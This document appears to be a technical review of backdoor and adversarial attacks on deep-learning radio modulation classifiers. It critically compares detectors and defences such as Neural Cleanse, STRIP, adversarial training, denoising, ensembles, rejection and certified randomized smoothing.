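The attribution-guided attack had a large advantage in heavy noise and none over the 2024 attack at 16 dB. It worked about equally well against a recurrent network and a fully connected one, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Salmi and Bogucka attribute the advantage to the trigger's position, since a trigger in the most influential part of the signal should survive noise better. But the three attacks also use different patterns, and the study did not test the new pattern at a random position, so the pattern may account for part of the difference.

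The result at −16 dB is surprising because the noise was more than a thousand times as strong as even the strongest trigger in the study. At that SNR, the noise has about 40 times the signal's power, and the trigger was 15 dB weaker than the signal in its window. The poisoned network may have detected the trigger anyway, or it may have tended to assign the target label to signals too noisy to identify. Clean accuracy would not reveal such a tendency if the network only replaced one wrong label with another. Salmi and Bogucka do not report the share of trigger-free signals from other classes that received the target label, which would be a useful control.

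The attack was also tested only on simulated signals, and the attacker had the complete training set and could change its labels. Salmi and Bogucka call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the network's parameters or design. But computing the attributions requires some classifier's outputs, so the attacker would still have to query the target or train a substitute. Salmi and Bogucka report a poisoning ratio of about 4%, but they calculate it from the length of the window relative to the signal, so it is unclear what share of the training signals carried the trigger.

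### Three ways to look for a backdoor

The best-known detectors come from image recognition, and each looks for a different side effect of the hidden rule.

Neural Cleanse examines the finished network. For every label, it searches for the smallest pattern that moves signals of all other classes to that label. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so its target label should need a much smaller pattern than the rest. The method measures this difference with an anomaly index and treats values above 2 as suspicious. Suppose the median pattern size is 50, the typical distance from the median is 5, and one label needs a pattern of only 20. Its index is 30/(1.48 × 5), or about 4, where 1.48 is a standard scaling factor. The method assumes that the attacker has infected only a minority of the labels and that one trigger works on nearly all inputs.

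*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines inputs while the network is running. It blends each incoming image with many others and records the network's answers. The answers should vary for a normal image, but a trigger may dominate every blend and keep the answer the same. Entropy measures this variation and is zero when all the answers agree. On images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall while rejecting 1% of clean ones.

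Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples in the training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, observed that a network gives poisoned and genuine examples the same label for different reasons. They collect the outputs of its last hidden layer for all examples with one label and divide them into two groups. A poisoned class tends to split cleanly, with the poison in the smaller group. To check, they can retrain the network without one group and see whether it assigns those examples to another class. They found almost all the poison in their image and text datasets.

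Salmi and Bogucka applied all three detectors to the attacks in their attribution study.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse index | STRIP: entropy gap and detection confidence | Activation clustering: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions (2023) | 1.1 | 0.05, 60% | 29.3% |
| Random vectors (2024) | 2.6 | 0.8, 95% | 72.2% |
| Position chosen by attribution | 0.92–1.13 | 0.02, 54% | 8.15% |

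All three detectors caught the 2024 attack, but none reliably caught the attribution-guided one. Two of the results need confirmation because the Neural Cleanse range and the 54% for STRIP are identical to the figures Salmi and Bogucka printed for their amplifier attack, which uses a different trigger. In the amplifier paper, they explained the Neural Cleanse result by saying that an added pattern can't imitate clipping distortion. That explanation does not fit the attribution-guided trigger, which is itself an added pattern.

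The result for activation clustering is new, but other studies make it plausible. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the method separates poisoned from clean images poorly when the trigger is subtle. The method can also raise false alarms, because *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found sets of clean images that split into groups as clearly as sets containing triggered images.

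Earlier radio studies were more encouraging. Huang, Liu and Wang found that activation clustering reliably detected the poison they had hidden, but it made up 40% of its class. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu separated clean from poisoned signals with more than 98% accuracy when 80 were poisoned. However, they trained the classifier that separated the signals on examples of both kinds, and an owner who has never seen the poison would not have those examples.

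### What clean data and retraining would remove

Data provenance is the record of where each training signal came from, who labelled it and what has happened to it since. If the owner computes a cryptographic hash of every recording and its label and stores the hashes safely, nobody can later alter either one without changing the hash. This would stop attacks that edit a stored dataset, such as the 2019 rotation attack. This conclusion rests on the cryptography, as none of these radio studies measured how such a control affects attack success.

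A hash can't show that a recording was clean to begin with. If the received signal already contained a trigger, the hash will protect the poisoned recording. The owner therefore also needs to control the transmitters and get labels from an independent source. Independent labels would block the two attacks by Salmi and Bogucka, which depend on false labels, but not the hidden attack, whose labels are correct. The owner would have to prevent the hidden attack by refusing signals from untrusted sources.

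Limiting how much data any one supplier contributes would probably help too, because attacks usually succeed more often with more poisoned data. Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor in a traffic-sign network when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class. But the amplifier attack needed to poison only 5% of all symbols, so owners cannot assume that any share is safe.

Retraining can remove the backdoor if the classifier's owner finds the poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues took a digit classifier whose training data was one-third poisoned, gave the poisoned images their correct labels, and continued training. On a test set that included triggered images, the error fell from between 31% and 35% for each digit to less than 2%. This took 14 passes through the relabelled images, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. The repair depended on finding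 nearly all the poisoned examples. A search as unsuccessful as the one for the attribution-guided attack would miss most of them.

Retraining is less dependable when the backdoor came with someone else's network. In *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in general-purpose networks that others could download and adapt to recognise their own Wi-Fi or LoRa devices. They did this without seeing the victims' data or labels. After the victims fine-tuned the networks on clean data, the triggers still caused errors at a high rate in most cases. Even when the victims updated 60% of the parameters, only one network showed a slight drop in that rate. The networks identified devices, not modulations, but the same kind of attack is possible wherever people adapt a downloaded network.

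A new network trained from random starting values on trusted data would not learn a planted rule, since neither the data nor the starting values would contain it. The network could still have weaknesses that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes patterns that work like triggers on normally trained image networks, and universal perturbations also work without poisoned training data.

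## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Radio operators can place little reliance on a defence that works only while it stays secret, because attackers can read the same papers as defenders. A defence should therefore be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. The tester should state the attack's perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), since a weak attack can make a defence look strong. The tester should also report accuracy on clean signals beside accuracy under attack. A classifier that labels every signal BPSK is useless, but it can appear robust because no perturbation changes its output. Published tests of modulation classifiers rarely meet all of these conditions.

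### Defences that only hide the gradient

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can stop them by making the gradient useless while leaving the classifier as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a receiver rounds every I and Q value to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classifying the signal. A tiny change in a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM no direction to move in. But an attacker can compute the gradient on the same network without the rounding, then shift every value by 0.1 in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. About half the values will then round to a different number, so the perturbation still reaches the network.

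Random processing can also mask gradients, because each calculation gives a different gradient. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A reader who can't rerun the experiment can still suspect masking if PGD does less damage than a single-step attack, if perturbations computed on another network do more damage than those computed on the target, or if accuracy stays high however strong the attack becomes.

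AutoAttack, a suite that Croce and Hein published in 2020, makes some of these checks routine. It runs four attacks and counts a signal as safe only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses differences between the network's scores, which still give a usable gradient when the network is extremely confident. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, called Square, needs no gradient because it tries random changes and keeps those that help.

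AutoAttack is not adaptive in itself, because it attacks whatever program the tester gives it. If the tester leaves out the defence, the result applies only to the undefended classifier.

### Training on attacked signals

Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains the classifier on attacked signals with their correct labels. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2018:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε ]

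The inner problem, finding the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss, is the one a white-box attacker solves. In the outer problem, the defender adjusts the parameters θ to lower that worst-case loss. Training runs PGD on each batch of signals, updates θ using the perturbed batch, and repeats with the new θ. Ten PGD steps add ten gradient calculations to each update, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

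This defence doesn't depend on hiding anything, but it requires the network to give the same answer everywhere within a distance ε of each training signal. If a 16QAM recording and a 64QAM recording are less than 2ε apart, some signals lie within ε of both, so no classifier can meet the requirement for both recordings. Clean accuracy therefore tends to fall as ε grows.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* uses adversarial training as the baseline for a new defence. The classifier was a ResNet with six blocks, and the signals were the 24 modulations of RML2018.01A at an SNR of 10 dB. During training, PGD could change each I and Q value by up to 0.16. The adversarially trained network classified about 64% of clean signals correctly, as calculated from the published comparison with the new defence. The original network scored 80% on signals that the new defence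 had slightly altered, so its accuracy without any defence was probably higher.

The paper doesn't give these limits as PSRs. If the signals have an average power of 1, changing both I and Q by 0.16 adds a perturbation with a power of 2 × 0.16², or 0.051, which is a PSR of about −13 dB. The range of 0.1 to 0.2 used in testing then corresponds to at most −17 to −11 dB, since PGD need not change every value by the full amount. But the paper's attack formula keeps all values between 0 and 1. If the experimenters rescaled the signals from a range of −2 to 2 to fit, every PSR would be 12 dB higher.

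Adversarial training also has a reputation for failing against attacks it hasn't seen. In this experiment, accuracy was at most 35% under PGD with a limit of 0.1, but it fell to about 30% under DeepFool and 32% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, neither of which appeared in training. (DeepFool steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary between two labels.)

In principle, the attack algorithm shouldn't matter, because the inner problem covers every perturbation within the limit. An unfamiliar algorithm should succeed only if PGD solved the inner problem badly during training. But an attack with a different limit could succeed even if PGD solved it well. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner seek a small total energy without capping individual values, and the paper limits their number of steps instead of their power, so they may have used larger perturbations than the network had trained for.

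### Meta-learning for unfamiliar attacks

Meta-learning trains a network to adapt to a new task from a few examples. In *Adaptive Meta-learning-based Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*, Bamdad, Owfi and Afghah (2025) treated each kind of attack as a task. They trained eleven substitute networks on RML2016.10a and ran five attack methods on each, which gave 55 sets of perturbed signals. They used 50 for training and five for testing.

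Each training round splits one set into two parts, called support and query:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_support(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇L_query(θ′)

The program first takes one or more ordinary training steps on the support part, which produces temporary parameters θ′. It then changes the starting parameters θ so that θ′ would have done better on the query part. Over many rounds, θ becomes a starting point from which a short adjustment works well. The numbers α and β set the sizes of the two kinds of step.

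After this training, the classifier needed 2 labelled signals per modulation from a new attack to reach the accuracy that an ordinary adversarially trained classifier reached with 30. It adjusted in about 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary classifier. Even with no examples of the new attack, the meta-learned classifiers were more accurate than the ordinary one was with 10 per modulation.

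The attacks were less new than this suggests, because every test attack used a method that was also used in training, though on a different substitute network. Each of the five methods appears in eleven of the 55 sets, so holding out five sets can't remove any method. The comparison also favoured meta-learning, because the ordinary classifier was trained on one attack and the meta-learned classifiers on fifty sets. Training the ordinary classifier on all fifty sets would show how much of the gain came from the variety of attacks alone.

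A later version by the same group, *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, also handles a change of radio channel. The classifier trains on RML2016.10a and must then, while under attack, recognise seven modulations from RML2018.01A, which simulates a harsher channel. A second network learns to predict which dataset a signal came from, using the classifier's internal features. The classifier learns to label signals correctly while making the second network fail, so its features become similar on both channels.

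| Training before deployment | No adaptation | 10 labelled signals per modulation | 10 labelled signals, plus channel adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signals only | 20.4% | 36.2% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 34.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Meta-learning | 46.4% | 54.8% | 60.9% |

These figures are accuracies under attack, converted from the published error rates. Random guessing would score 14.3%. Meta-learning and channel adaptation each help, and combining them works best, but the classifier still mislabels four in ten signals.

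Neither study reports the PSR or tests its defence against an attacker who knows the finished classifier. The min-max formula requires training on attacks against the classifier's own parameters, but all the perturbations, including those used in training, came from substitute networks. The adaptation also needs labelled signals. The later paper assumes these will come from pilots, which a spectrum monitor doesn't have. Continuing to train the classifier on received signals also gives an attacker a new way to poison its training data.

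### Cleaning the signal before classification

Instead of changing the classifier, a purifier tries to remove the perturbation from the signal. Some purifiers filter out high frequencies, and others use attributions to decide which samples to repair. The JiT-based denoiser is a network that learns what unattacked signals look like. (JiT stands for "just image transformer", the image-generating method that inspired it.)

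During training, the program mixes a clean signal x with random noise n:

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·n

The network learns to recover x from x_t and t, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure signal). The loss is the squared error of the recovered signal divided by (1 − t)², which multiplies the squared error by about 44 at t = 0.85 but only by 4 at t = 0.5. Training used no attacked signals and took 1.21 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training.

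In use, the receiver passes the received signal through the denoiser without adding noise, then classifies the output. The denoiser also takes a fixed t, which sets the assumed noise level. A low t removes more of the perturbation but also damages the signal. At t = 0.70, the classifier identified only 37.7% of clean signals correctly, compared with 70.0% at 0.85 and 80.4% at 0.90. The developers chose 0.85 for the comparison with adversarial training.

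| Attack | Weakest setting tested | Strongest setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| PGD with momentum | 34.6% | 22.8% |
| AutoAttack | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| DeepFool | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 63.7% | 61.3% |

The main reported gain over adversarial training is a relative improvement of at least 20.58% under PGD, or at least six or seven percentage points in absolute terms.

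The attacks appear not to have taken the denoiser into account. The paper describes perturbing a signal to fool the classifier and then cleaning it, and it reports no attack computed through both networks. Its results also suggest that the attacker didn't know about the denoiser. At t = 0.70, the system recognised 39.0% of signals attacked with PGD at the weakest setting but only 37.7% of clean ones, so an attacker who could see the whole system would do better by leaving the signal unchanged. AutoAttack also did less damage than plain PGD at the same limit, although two of its four parts are improved versions of PGD. This may be partly because AutoAttack ran for only 10 iterations, a tenth of its usual number.

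DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are especially poor tests of defences that clean the signal before classifying it. Both attacks stop close to the point where the undefended classifier changes its answer, so even slight cleaning can restore the original answer. An adaptive attacker would aim for a signal that is still misclassified after cleaning.

That attack would be straightforward. The denoiser D is an ordinary network that processes the signal once, with no rounding or random step, so the chain rule gives the gradient through both networks:

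gradient at x = J_D(x)ᵀ · (gradient of the classifier's loss at D(x))

Here J_D(x) describes how each output of the denoiser changes with each input. Standard training software computes the product automatically. Until someone runs PGD with this gradient, the table shows protection only against an attacker who doesn't know the denoiser exists.

The theory behind this defence is also open to doubt. Its developers assume that clean signals lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible recordings and that perturbations push them off it. But the "clean" signals in this test already contained noise with a tenth of the signal's power. If the signals have an average power of 1, the weakest perturbations were about 7 dB below that noise. Random noise spreads recordings in every direction, including off the surface, so being off it would hardly distinguish an attacked signal from a normal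 one.

### Passing the signal through a small codebook

*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* compresses the signal to leave little room for a perturbation, whereas a denoiser has no limit on how much detail it keeps. An encoder turns 1,024 IQ samples into 64 lists of numbers and replaces each list with one of 128 learned lists, called codewords. The result needs 64 × 7 = 448 bits, about 1/146 of the 65,536 bits in the original samples.

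Training aims to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β·I(Z; X)

where X is the signal, Z its compressed form and Y the correct answer. I(Z; Y) measures how much Z reveals about Y, so the formula rewards keeping what helps with the answer and penalises keeping anything else about the signal. The weight β sets the balance. Since nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a deep network, the training loss uses approximations.

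The developers built one system that rebuilds a full signal from the codewords and passes it to an ordinary classifier, and another that classifies the codewords directly. They tested both on six signal types at high SNR: 4ASK, 8PAM, 16PSK, 32QAM, 2FSK and OFDM. The table shows accuracy when the attacker could change each value by 0.1.

| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100% | – | about 33% |
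| Signal rebuilt without codewords | – | 84% | 54% |
| Signal rebuilt from codewords | – | over 95% | over 95% |
| Codewords classified directly | 99.47% | over 90% | about 90% |

A limit of 0.1 corresponds to a PSR of at most −17 dB if the signals have an average power of 1, but the paper says only that they were normalised. If each recording was scaled to a peak of 1 instead, its average power would be lower and the PSR several decibels higher. The clean score of 100% shows that these six types are easy to tell apart, so a classifier can tolerate a larger perturbation here than when it has to distinguish 16QAM from 64QAM.

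The two codeword systems seem to have faced different attackers. For the system that rebuilds the signal, the paper describes attacking the ordinary classifier's input and then passing the result through the codebook, so the attacker apparently ignored the defence. This could explain why that system scored slightly higher. The direct system's attacker used the defended classifier's own parameters, which is a fairer test.

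Even so, masking could account for the direct system's 90%. Choosing the nearest codeword is a form of rounding, with the same zero gradient as in the example above. This system instead chooses at random, giving closer codewords a higher probability, and training replaces the choice with a smooth approximation. The paper doesn't specify which gradient the attacker used or whether it averaged over random choices. An easy check would be to compute perturbations on the ordinary classifier, whose encoder has the same design, and apply them to the codeword classifier. If they did more damage than the direct attack, the 90% would overstate the system's robustness. A gradient-free attack such as Square would also test for masking, but the experiments include only FGSM and PGD.

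### Ensembles and autoencoder pre-training

Perturbations often lose strength when they move from one network to another. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence on this. They trained networks on the IQ samples and on their Fourier transform, which lists how much of each frequency the signal contains. FGSM computed on a convolutional IQ network cut that network's accuracy from 99% to 39%, while the matching frequency network still classified 89.5% of the same signals correctly. The final system averages the answers of eight networks, four for each representation, all trained on slightly noisy copies of the signals. (Randomised smoothing, which can come with a proof, adds noise during classification as well.)

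The attacker in the main test knew none of the eight networks and computed its perturbations on VT-CNN2. The signals were CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK at an SNR of 18 dB. The test measured accuracy under a multi-step attack at a PSR of about −10 dB.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None (VT-CNN2) | 22.2% |
| Ensemble of identical designs | 25.9% |
| One network trained with noise | 47.9% |
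| Autoencoder pre-training | 65.3% |
| Ensemble over time and frequency | 90.5% |

The result shows that variety helps against an attacker who has to guess, but not whether it helps against one who knows the system. The Fourier transform is fixed, reversible and preserves relative power, so a perturbation of the frequencies is also a perturbation of the IQ samples with the same PSR. An attacker with all eight networks can average their losses and run PGD on the whole ensemble, an attack Sahay and colleagues did not test. The ensemble's advantage over autoencoder pre-training largely disappeared on four signal types from RML2018.01A.

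Another of their tests shows why a defended model's accuracy under attack should be compared with an undefended model's. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for how confident the classifier must be in its wrong answer. At the highest value tested, the ensemble scored 99.3% on IQ perturbations, but the undefended VT-CNN2 scored 94.1%, so the attack mostly failed even without a defence.

Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed autoencoder pre-training in *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*. An autoencoder learns to compress a signal, here from 2,048 numbers to 256, and then rebuild the original. The classifier reuses the compressing half, including its learned parameters. This is intended to make the classifier ignore small details that an attacker could exploit.

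Pre-training adds no separate step to the receiver, so an attacker who has the classifier's parameters knows the whole defence. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues tested it against such an attacker on BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM, and the pre-trained network lost much less accuracy than one trained in the usual way. But they showed results only for single-step FGSM. Pre-training also slightly reduced accuracy on clean signals.

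### Refusing doubtful signals

A classifier can also reject a signal instead of labelling it. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, fed the outputs of VT-CNN2's last layer to a second classifier, a support vector machine, which scores a signal by its similarity to stored training examples. If no modulation scores above a threshold, the system rejects the signal. They set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly.

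They also made the network less confident by adding noise to the training signals and softening the labels. The label for the correct modulation became about 0.91 instead of 1, and the labels for the other ten became about 0.01 each instead of 0.

The attack, written against this defence, computes the gradient through both the support vector machine and the network. It succeeds only if the label is wrong and the score is above the threshold. The table shows the share of attacked signals at an SNR of 10 dB that the system classified correctly or rejected.

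| Modulation | No defence, PSR −20 dB | Rejection, PSR −20 dB | No defence, PSR −10 dB | Rejection, PSR −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| 64QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| GFSK | 74.5% | 89.5% | 1.3% | 36.3% |

Across the nine modulations Zhang and colleagues list, rejection raised the average from 43% to 74% at −20 dB and from 7% to 32% at −10 dB. The attacker therefore needs more power, but rejection barely protects phase-shift keying at −10 dB.

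The attack again takes one gradient step for each possible wrong label. This probably makes the defence look stronger than it is, because PGD, which takes several steps, succeeded far more often than a single-step attack in the 2025 tests on vision transformers by Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues.

Whether a rejection counts as a success depends on what the receiver is used for. A rejection warns the operator that something is wrong and saves a futile attempt at decoding. But someone hiding a transmission from an eavesdropper succeeds if the eavesdropper gives up. A jammer can likewise disable a spectrum monitor by making it reject everything.

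### Looking for statistical traces

Detection raises an alarm when a group of signals looks unusual, without changing the classifier. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, used the peak-to-average power ratio, which is a signal's highest momentary power divided by its average power. Distance reduces both by the same factor, so a simple channel doesn't change the ratio. Each modulation has a typical range of ratios, and FGSM changes that range.

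The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was used to compare the ratios of attacked signals with those of legitimate signals of the same modulation. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution. A small p-value suggests an attack. FGSM could change each value by 0.1.

| Modulation | Attacked, 50 signals | Legitimate, 50 signals | Attacked, 200 signals |
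|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.0044 | 0.0000000015 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.00006 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 0.36 | 0.0000000002 |
| 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 |

With 50 signals and an alarm threshold of 0.01, the test would miss the attack on 16QAM and raise a false alarm on legitimate BPSK. With 200 signals, it would still narrowly miss the attack on 16QAM. Collecting even 50 signals may take too long. At a million samples per second, 50 recordings of 1,024 samples last about 51 milliseconds, while electronic warfare may require decisions within one millisecond.

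A second test used the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities. This entropy shifts visibly under attack because an undefended network tends to classify attacked signals with low confidence. The test separated attacked from legitimate signals more clearly than the power ratio did.

Both tests rely on the attacker ignoring them. An attacker who knows about them could penalise unusual power peaks while computing the perturbation, or keep perturbing the signal until the classifier is as confident in the wrong answer as it is on normal signals. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller tried neither attack. The attacker could also perturb too few signals in each group to shift the statistics.

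Other defences can also make attacks harder to detect. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues ran a statistical test on the output probabilities of their autoencoder-pre-trained network, which gave a p-value of 0.5 for a group of 50 attacked 8PSK signals and about 0.16 for QPSK. The pre-training had made the attacked outputs look more like legitimate ones, so a receiver using both methods would not get the full benefit of each.

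### Which results can be compared

The table leaves out detection, which gives p-values for groups of signals instead of an accuracy. PSRs marked with an asterisk are calculated assuming an average signal power of 1.

| Defence | What the attacker knew | PSR | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 24 modulations | Probably the whole classifier | −17 dB or less* | about 64% | at most 35% (PGD) |
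| Denoiser, 24 modulations | Apparently only the classifier | −17 dB or less* | 70.0% | 42.3% (PGD) |
| Meta-learning with channel adaptation, 7 modulations | Substitute networks only | Not stated | Not stated | 60.9% (unseen combinations of attack and network) |
| Rebuilding from codewords, 6 signal types | Apparently only the classifier | −17 dB or less* | Not stated | over 95% (PGD) |
| Classifying codewords, 6 signal types | The defended classifier, gradient method unclear | −17 dB or less* | 99.47% | about 90% (PGD) |
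| Time-and-frequency ensemble, 4 modulations | One substitute network | about −10 dB | about 99% for its best single networks | 90.5% (multi-step) |
| Autoencoder pre-training, 4 modulations | One substitute network | about −10 dB | Not stated | 65.3% (multi-step) |
| Rejection, 9 modulations | The whole system, including the threshold | −20 dB | 10% of correct answers lost | 74% (single step) |
| Rejection, 9 modulations | The whole system, including the threshold | −10 dB | 10% of correct answers lost | 32% (single step) |

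The ensemble and autoencoder rows are directly comparable because they share the data, the substitute network and the attack. The two rejection rows are also directly comparable because they differ only in power. Adversarial training and the denoiser share a dataset, a classifier and a perturbation limit, but the attacker probably saw all of the first system and only half of the second. The two codeword rows have the same problem. The other pairs have too little in common to rank. The ensemble's 90.5% is not evidence that it is stronger than rejection, because the attacker knew far more about the rejection system.

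## What can be proved about a classifier's robustness?

If a defended classifier keeps 90% accuracy under PGD, PGD found no harmful perturbation for 90% of the signals. A better search might still find one. Any power limit allows infinitely many perturbations, so testing can't check them all. A certified defence instead provides a proof that, for a given signal, no added perturbation smaller than the certified radius changes the predicted class. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the perturbation, so it holds even against someone who knows every parameter of the classifier and its defence.

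Such proofs exist for modulation classifiers, but they cover perturbations much weaker than those in most attack experiments.

### Voting over noisy copies

Radio researchers have mainly used randomised smoothing, which turns an existing classifier f into a new one that takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out their procedure, which for a radio recording works like this:

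1. Make a small batch of copies of the recording and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every I and Q value. Classify the copies with f and note the most common label.
2. Make a much larger second batch, say 10,000 copies, and count how often f gives that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the label's true probability, at a chosen level of confidence.
4. If p is above ½, return the label and the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

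Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. The second batch has to be new, because estimating the winning label's probability from the same copies used to select it would overstate that probability. If 9,930 of 10,000 copies receive the winning label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that its true probability is at least 0.99.

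The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. The noisy copies form a cloud around the recording, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The defender knows only that a share p of the original cloud receives the winning label. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all the classifiers consistent with this fact, the one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the winning label's probability after the move is

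Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This worst-case probability stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No network with the same p can have a lower probability, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) holds for any f, including a large transformer. It is also the largest radius that anyone can prove from p alone.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the voting classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that correctly labeled 67% of unperturbed images. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, using a classifier that correctly labeled 44%. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate.

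### The radius in decibels

Take a recording of 1,024 complex samples with an average power of 1, so that its total energy is 1,024. Smoothing noise with σ = 0.1 on both I and Q has a power of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is 17 dB below the signal. With p = 0.99,

R = 0.1 × 2.326 ≈ 0.233

A perturbation of this length has an energy of 0.233², or about 0.054. Dividing by 1,024 gives a PSR of about −43 dB. The classifier can therefore withstand random noise nearly 400 times as powerful as the strongest perturbation it can be certified against.

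Raising σ doesn't close this gap, because both powers grow together. For N complex samples,

certified PSR = (noise power / signal power) × Φ⁻¹(p)² / 2N

as a plain ratio. To certify a PSR of −10 dB, the defender needs R = √102.4, or about 10.1. At the same p, that requires σ ≈ 4.35 and a noise power of about 38, which is 16 dB stronger than the signal. The table gives the power of the smoothing noise relative to the signal, again for p = 0.99.

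| PSR to certify | 128 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | +6.7 dB | +15.8 dB |
| −20 dB | −3.3 dB | +5.8 dB |
| −30 dB | −13.3 dB | −4.2 dB |

With noise 16 dB above the signal, even a noise-free recording would have an SNR of −16 dB at the network's input. GAMC, one of the best recent classifiers, averages only 43% accuracy between −20 and −2 dB on RML2016.10a, so 99% agreement on the correct label is hardly plausible. A PSR of −20 dB with 128 samples looks more realistic, because the noise would leave an SNR of about 3 dB, at which networks can still recognise some modulations.

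Randomized smoothing needs stronger noise for longer recordings because a fixed perturbation-to-signal ratio gives the attacker more total energy. Longer recordings also contain more evidence, which should help the network tolerate noise, as Cohen and colleagues argue for high-resolution images. But going from 128 to 1,024 samples multiplies the required noise power by eight, and the network is not guaranteed to tolerate that increase.

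Closer agreement among the copies helps only a little. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999999 roughly doubles the radius, a gain of 6 dB, but confirming the higher p with 99.9% confidence would take about 6.9 million copies, all with the same label. Even 10,000 copies are hard for a receiver to process if it has to decide within a millisecond, although it can classify many in parallel.

### Smoothing on modulation classifiers

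Kim and colleagues included an early version of this defence in their work on attacks over a channel. They trained VT-CNN2 with 20 noisy copies of each training signal at σ = 0.001, then classified 20 noisy copies of each received signal. The small amount of training noise improved accuracy, which they attribute to the network having more parameters than the dataset has signals.

The test-time method classifies noisy copies of a signal and checks whether the most common label leads by more than chance would explain. In one example, an attack had made the network label a 64QAM signal as 16QAM. Of the 20 noisy copies, the network labeled 14 as 64QAM and 6 as 16QAM. A lead that large would arise by chance about 11.5% of the time, which is above the 5% allowed at 95% confidence, so the classifier abstained. In another example, the attack had produced the label 8PSK, but the network labeled all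 20 copies as 64QAM, and the classifier returned that label.

Kim and colleagues call the second answer certified, but their test establishes only which label would win the vote, and they report no radius. If all 20 of 20 labels were identical, p would be at least about 0.86 with 95% confidence. The formula then gives R ≈ 1.1σ, which for 128 samples is a certified PSR 23 dB below that of the smoothing noise.

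*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds a low-pass filter to randomized smoothing, because noise and the perturbations from FGSM and PGD cover a wider range of frequencies than the signals do. The filter is a second-order Butterworth, a standard type with a smooth response, and it can come before or after the smoothing noise.

If the filter comes after the noise, it becomes part of f, and the radius formula stays the same. The filter can still enlarge the radius by removing some of the noise and so raising p.

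If the filter comes first, the smoothing proof applies to the filtered signal. Zhang and colleagues convert the radius R back to the original signal by dividing it by the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the filter can stretch the distance between two signals. For a low-pass filter that never amplifies any frequency, this factor is at most 1, so the radius doesn't shrink. The result is conservative for high-frequency perturbations, because the filter almost removes them and the classifier can withstand ones much larger than R. The radius is a more accurate measure for perturbations inside the signal's band, which pass through nearly intact.

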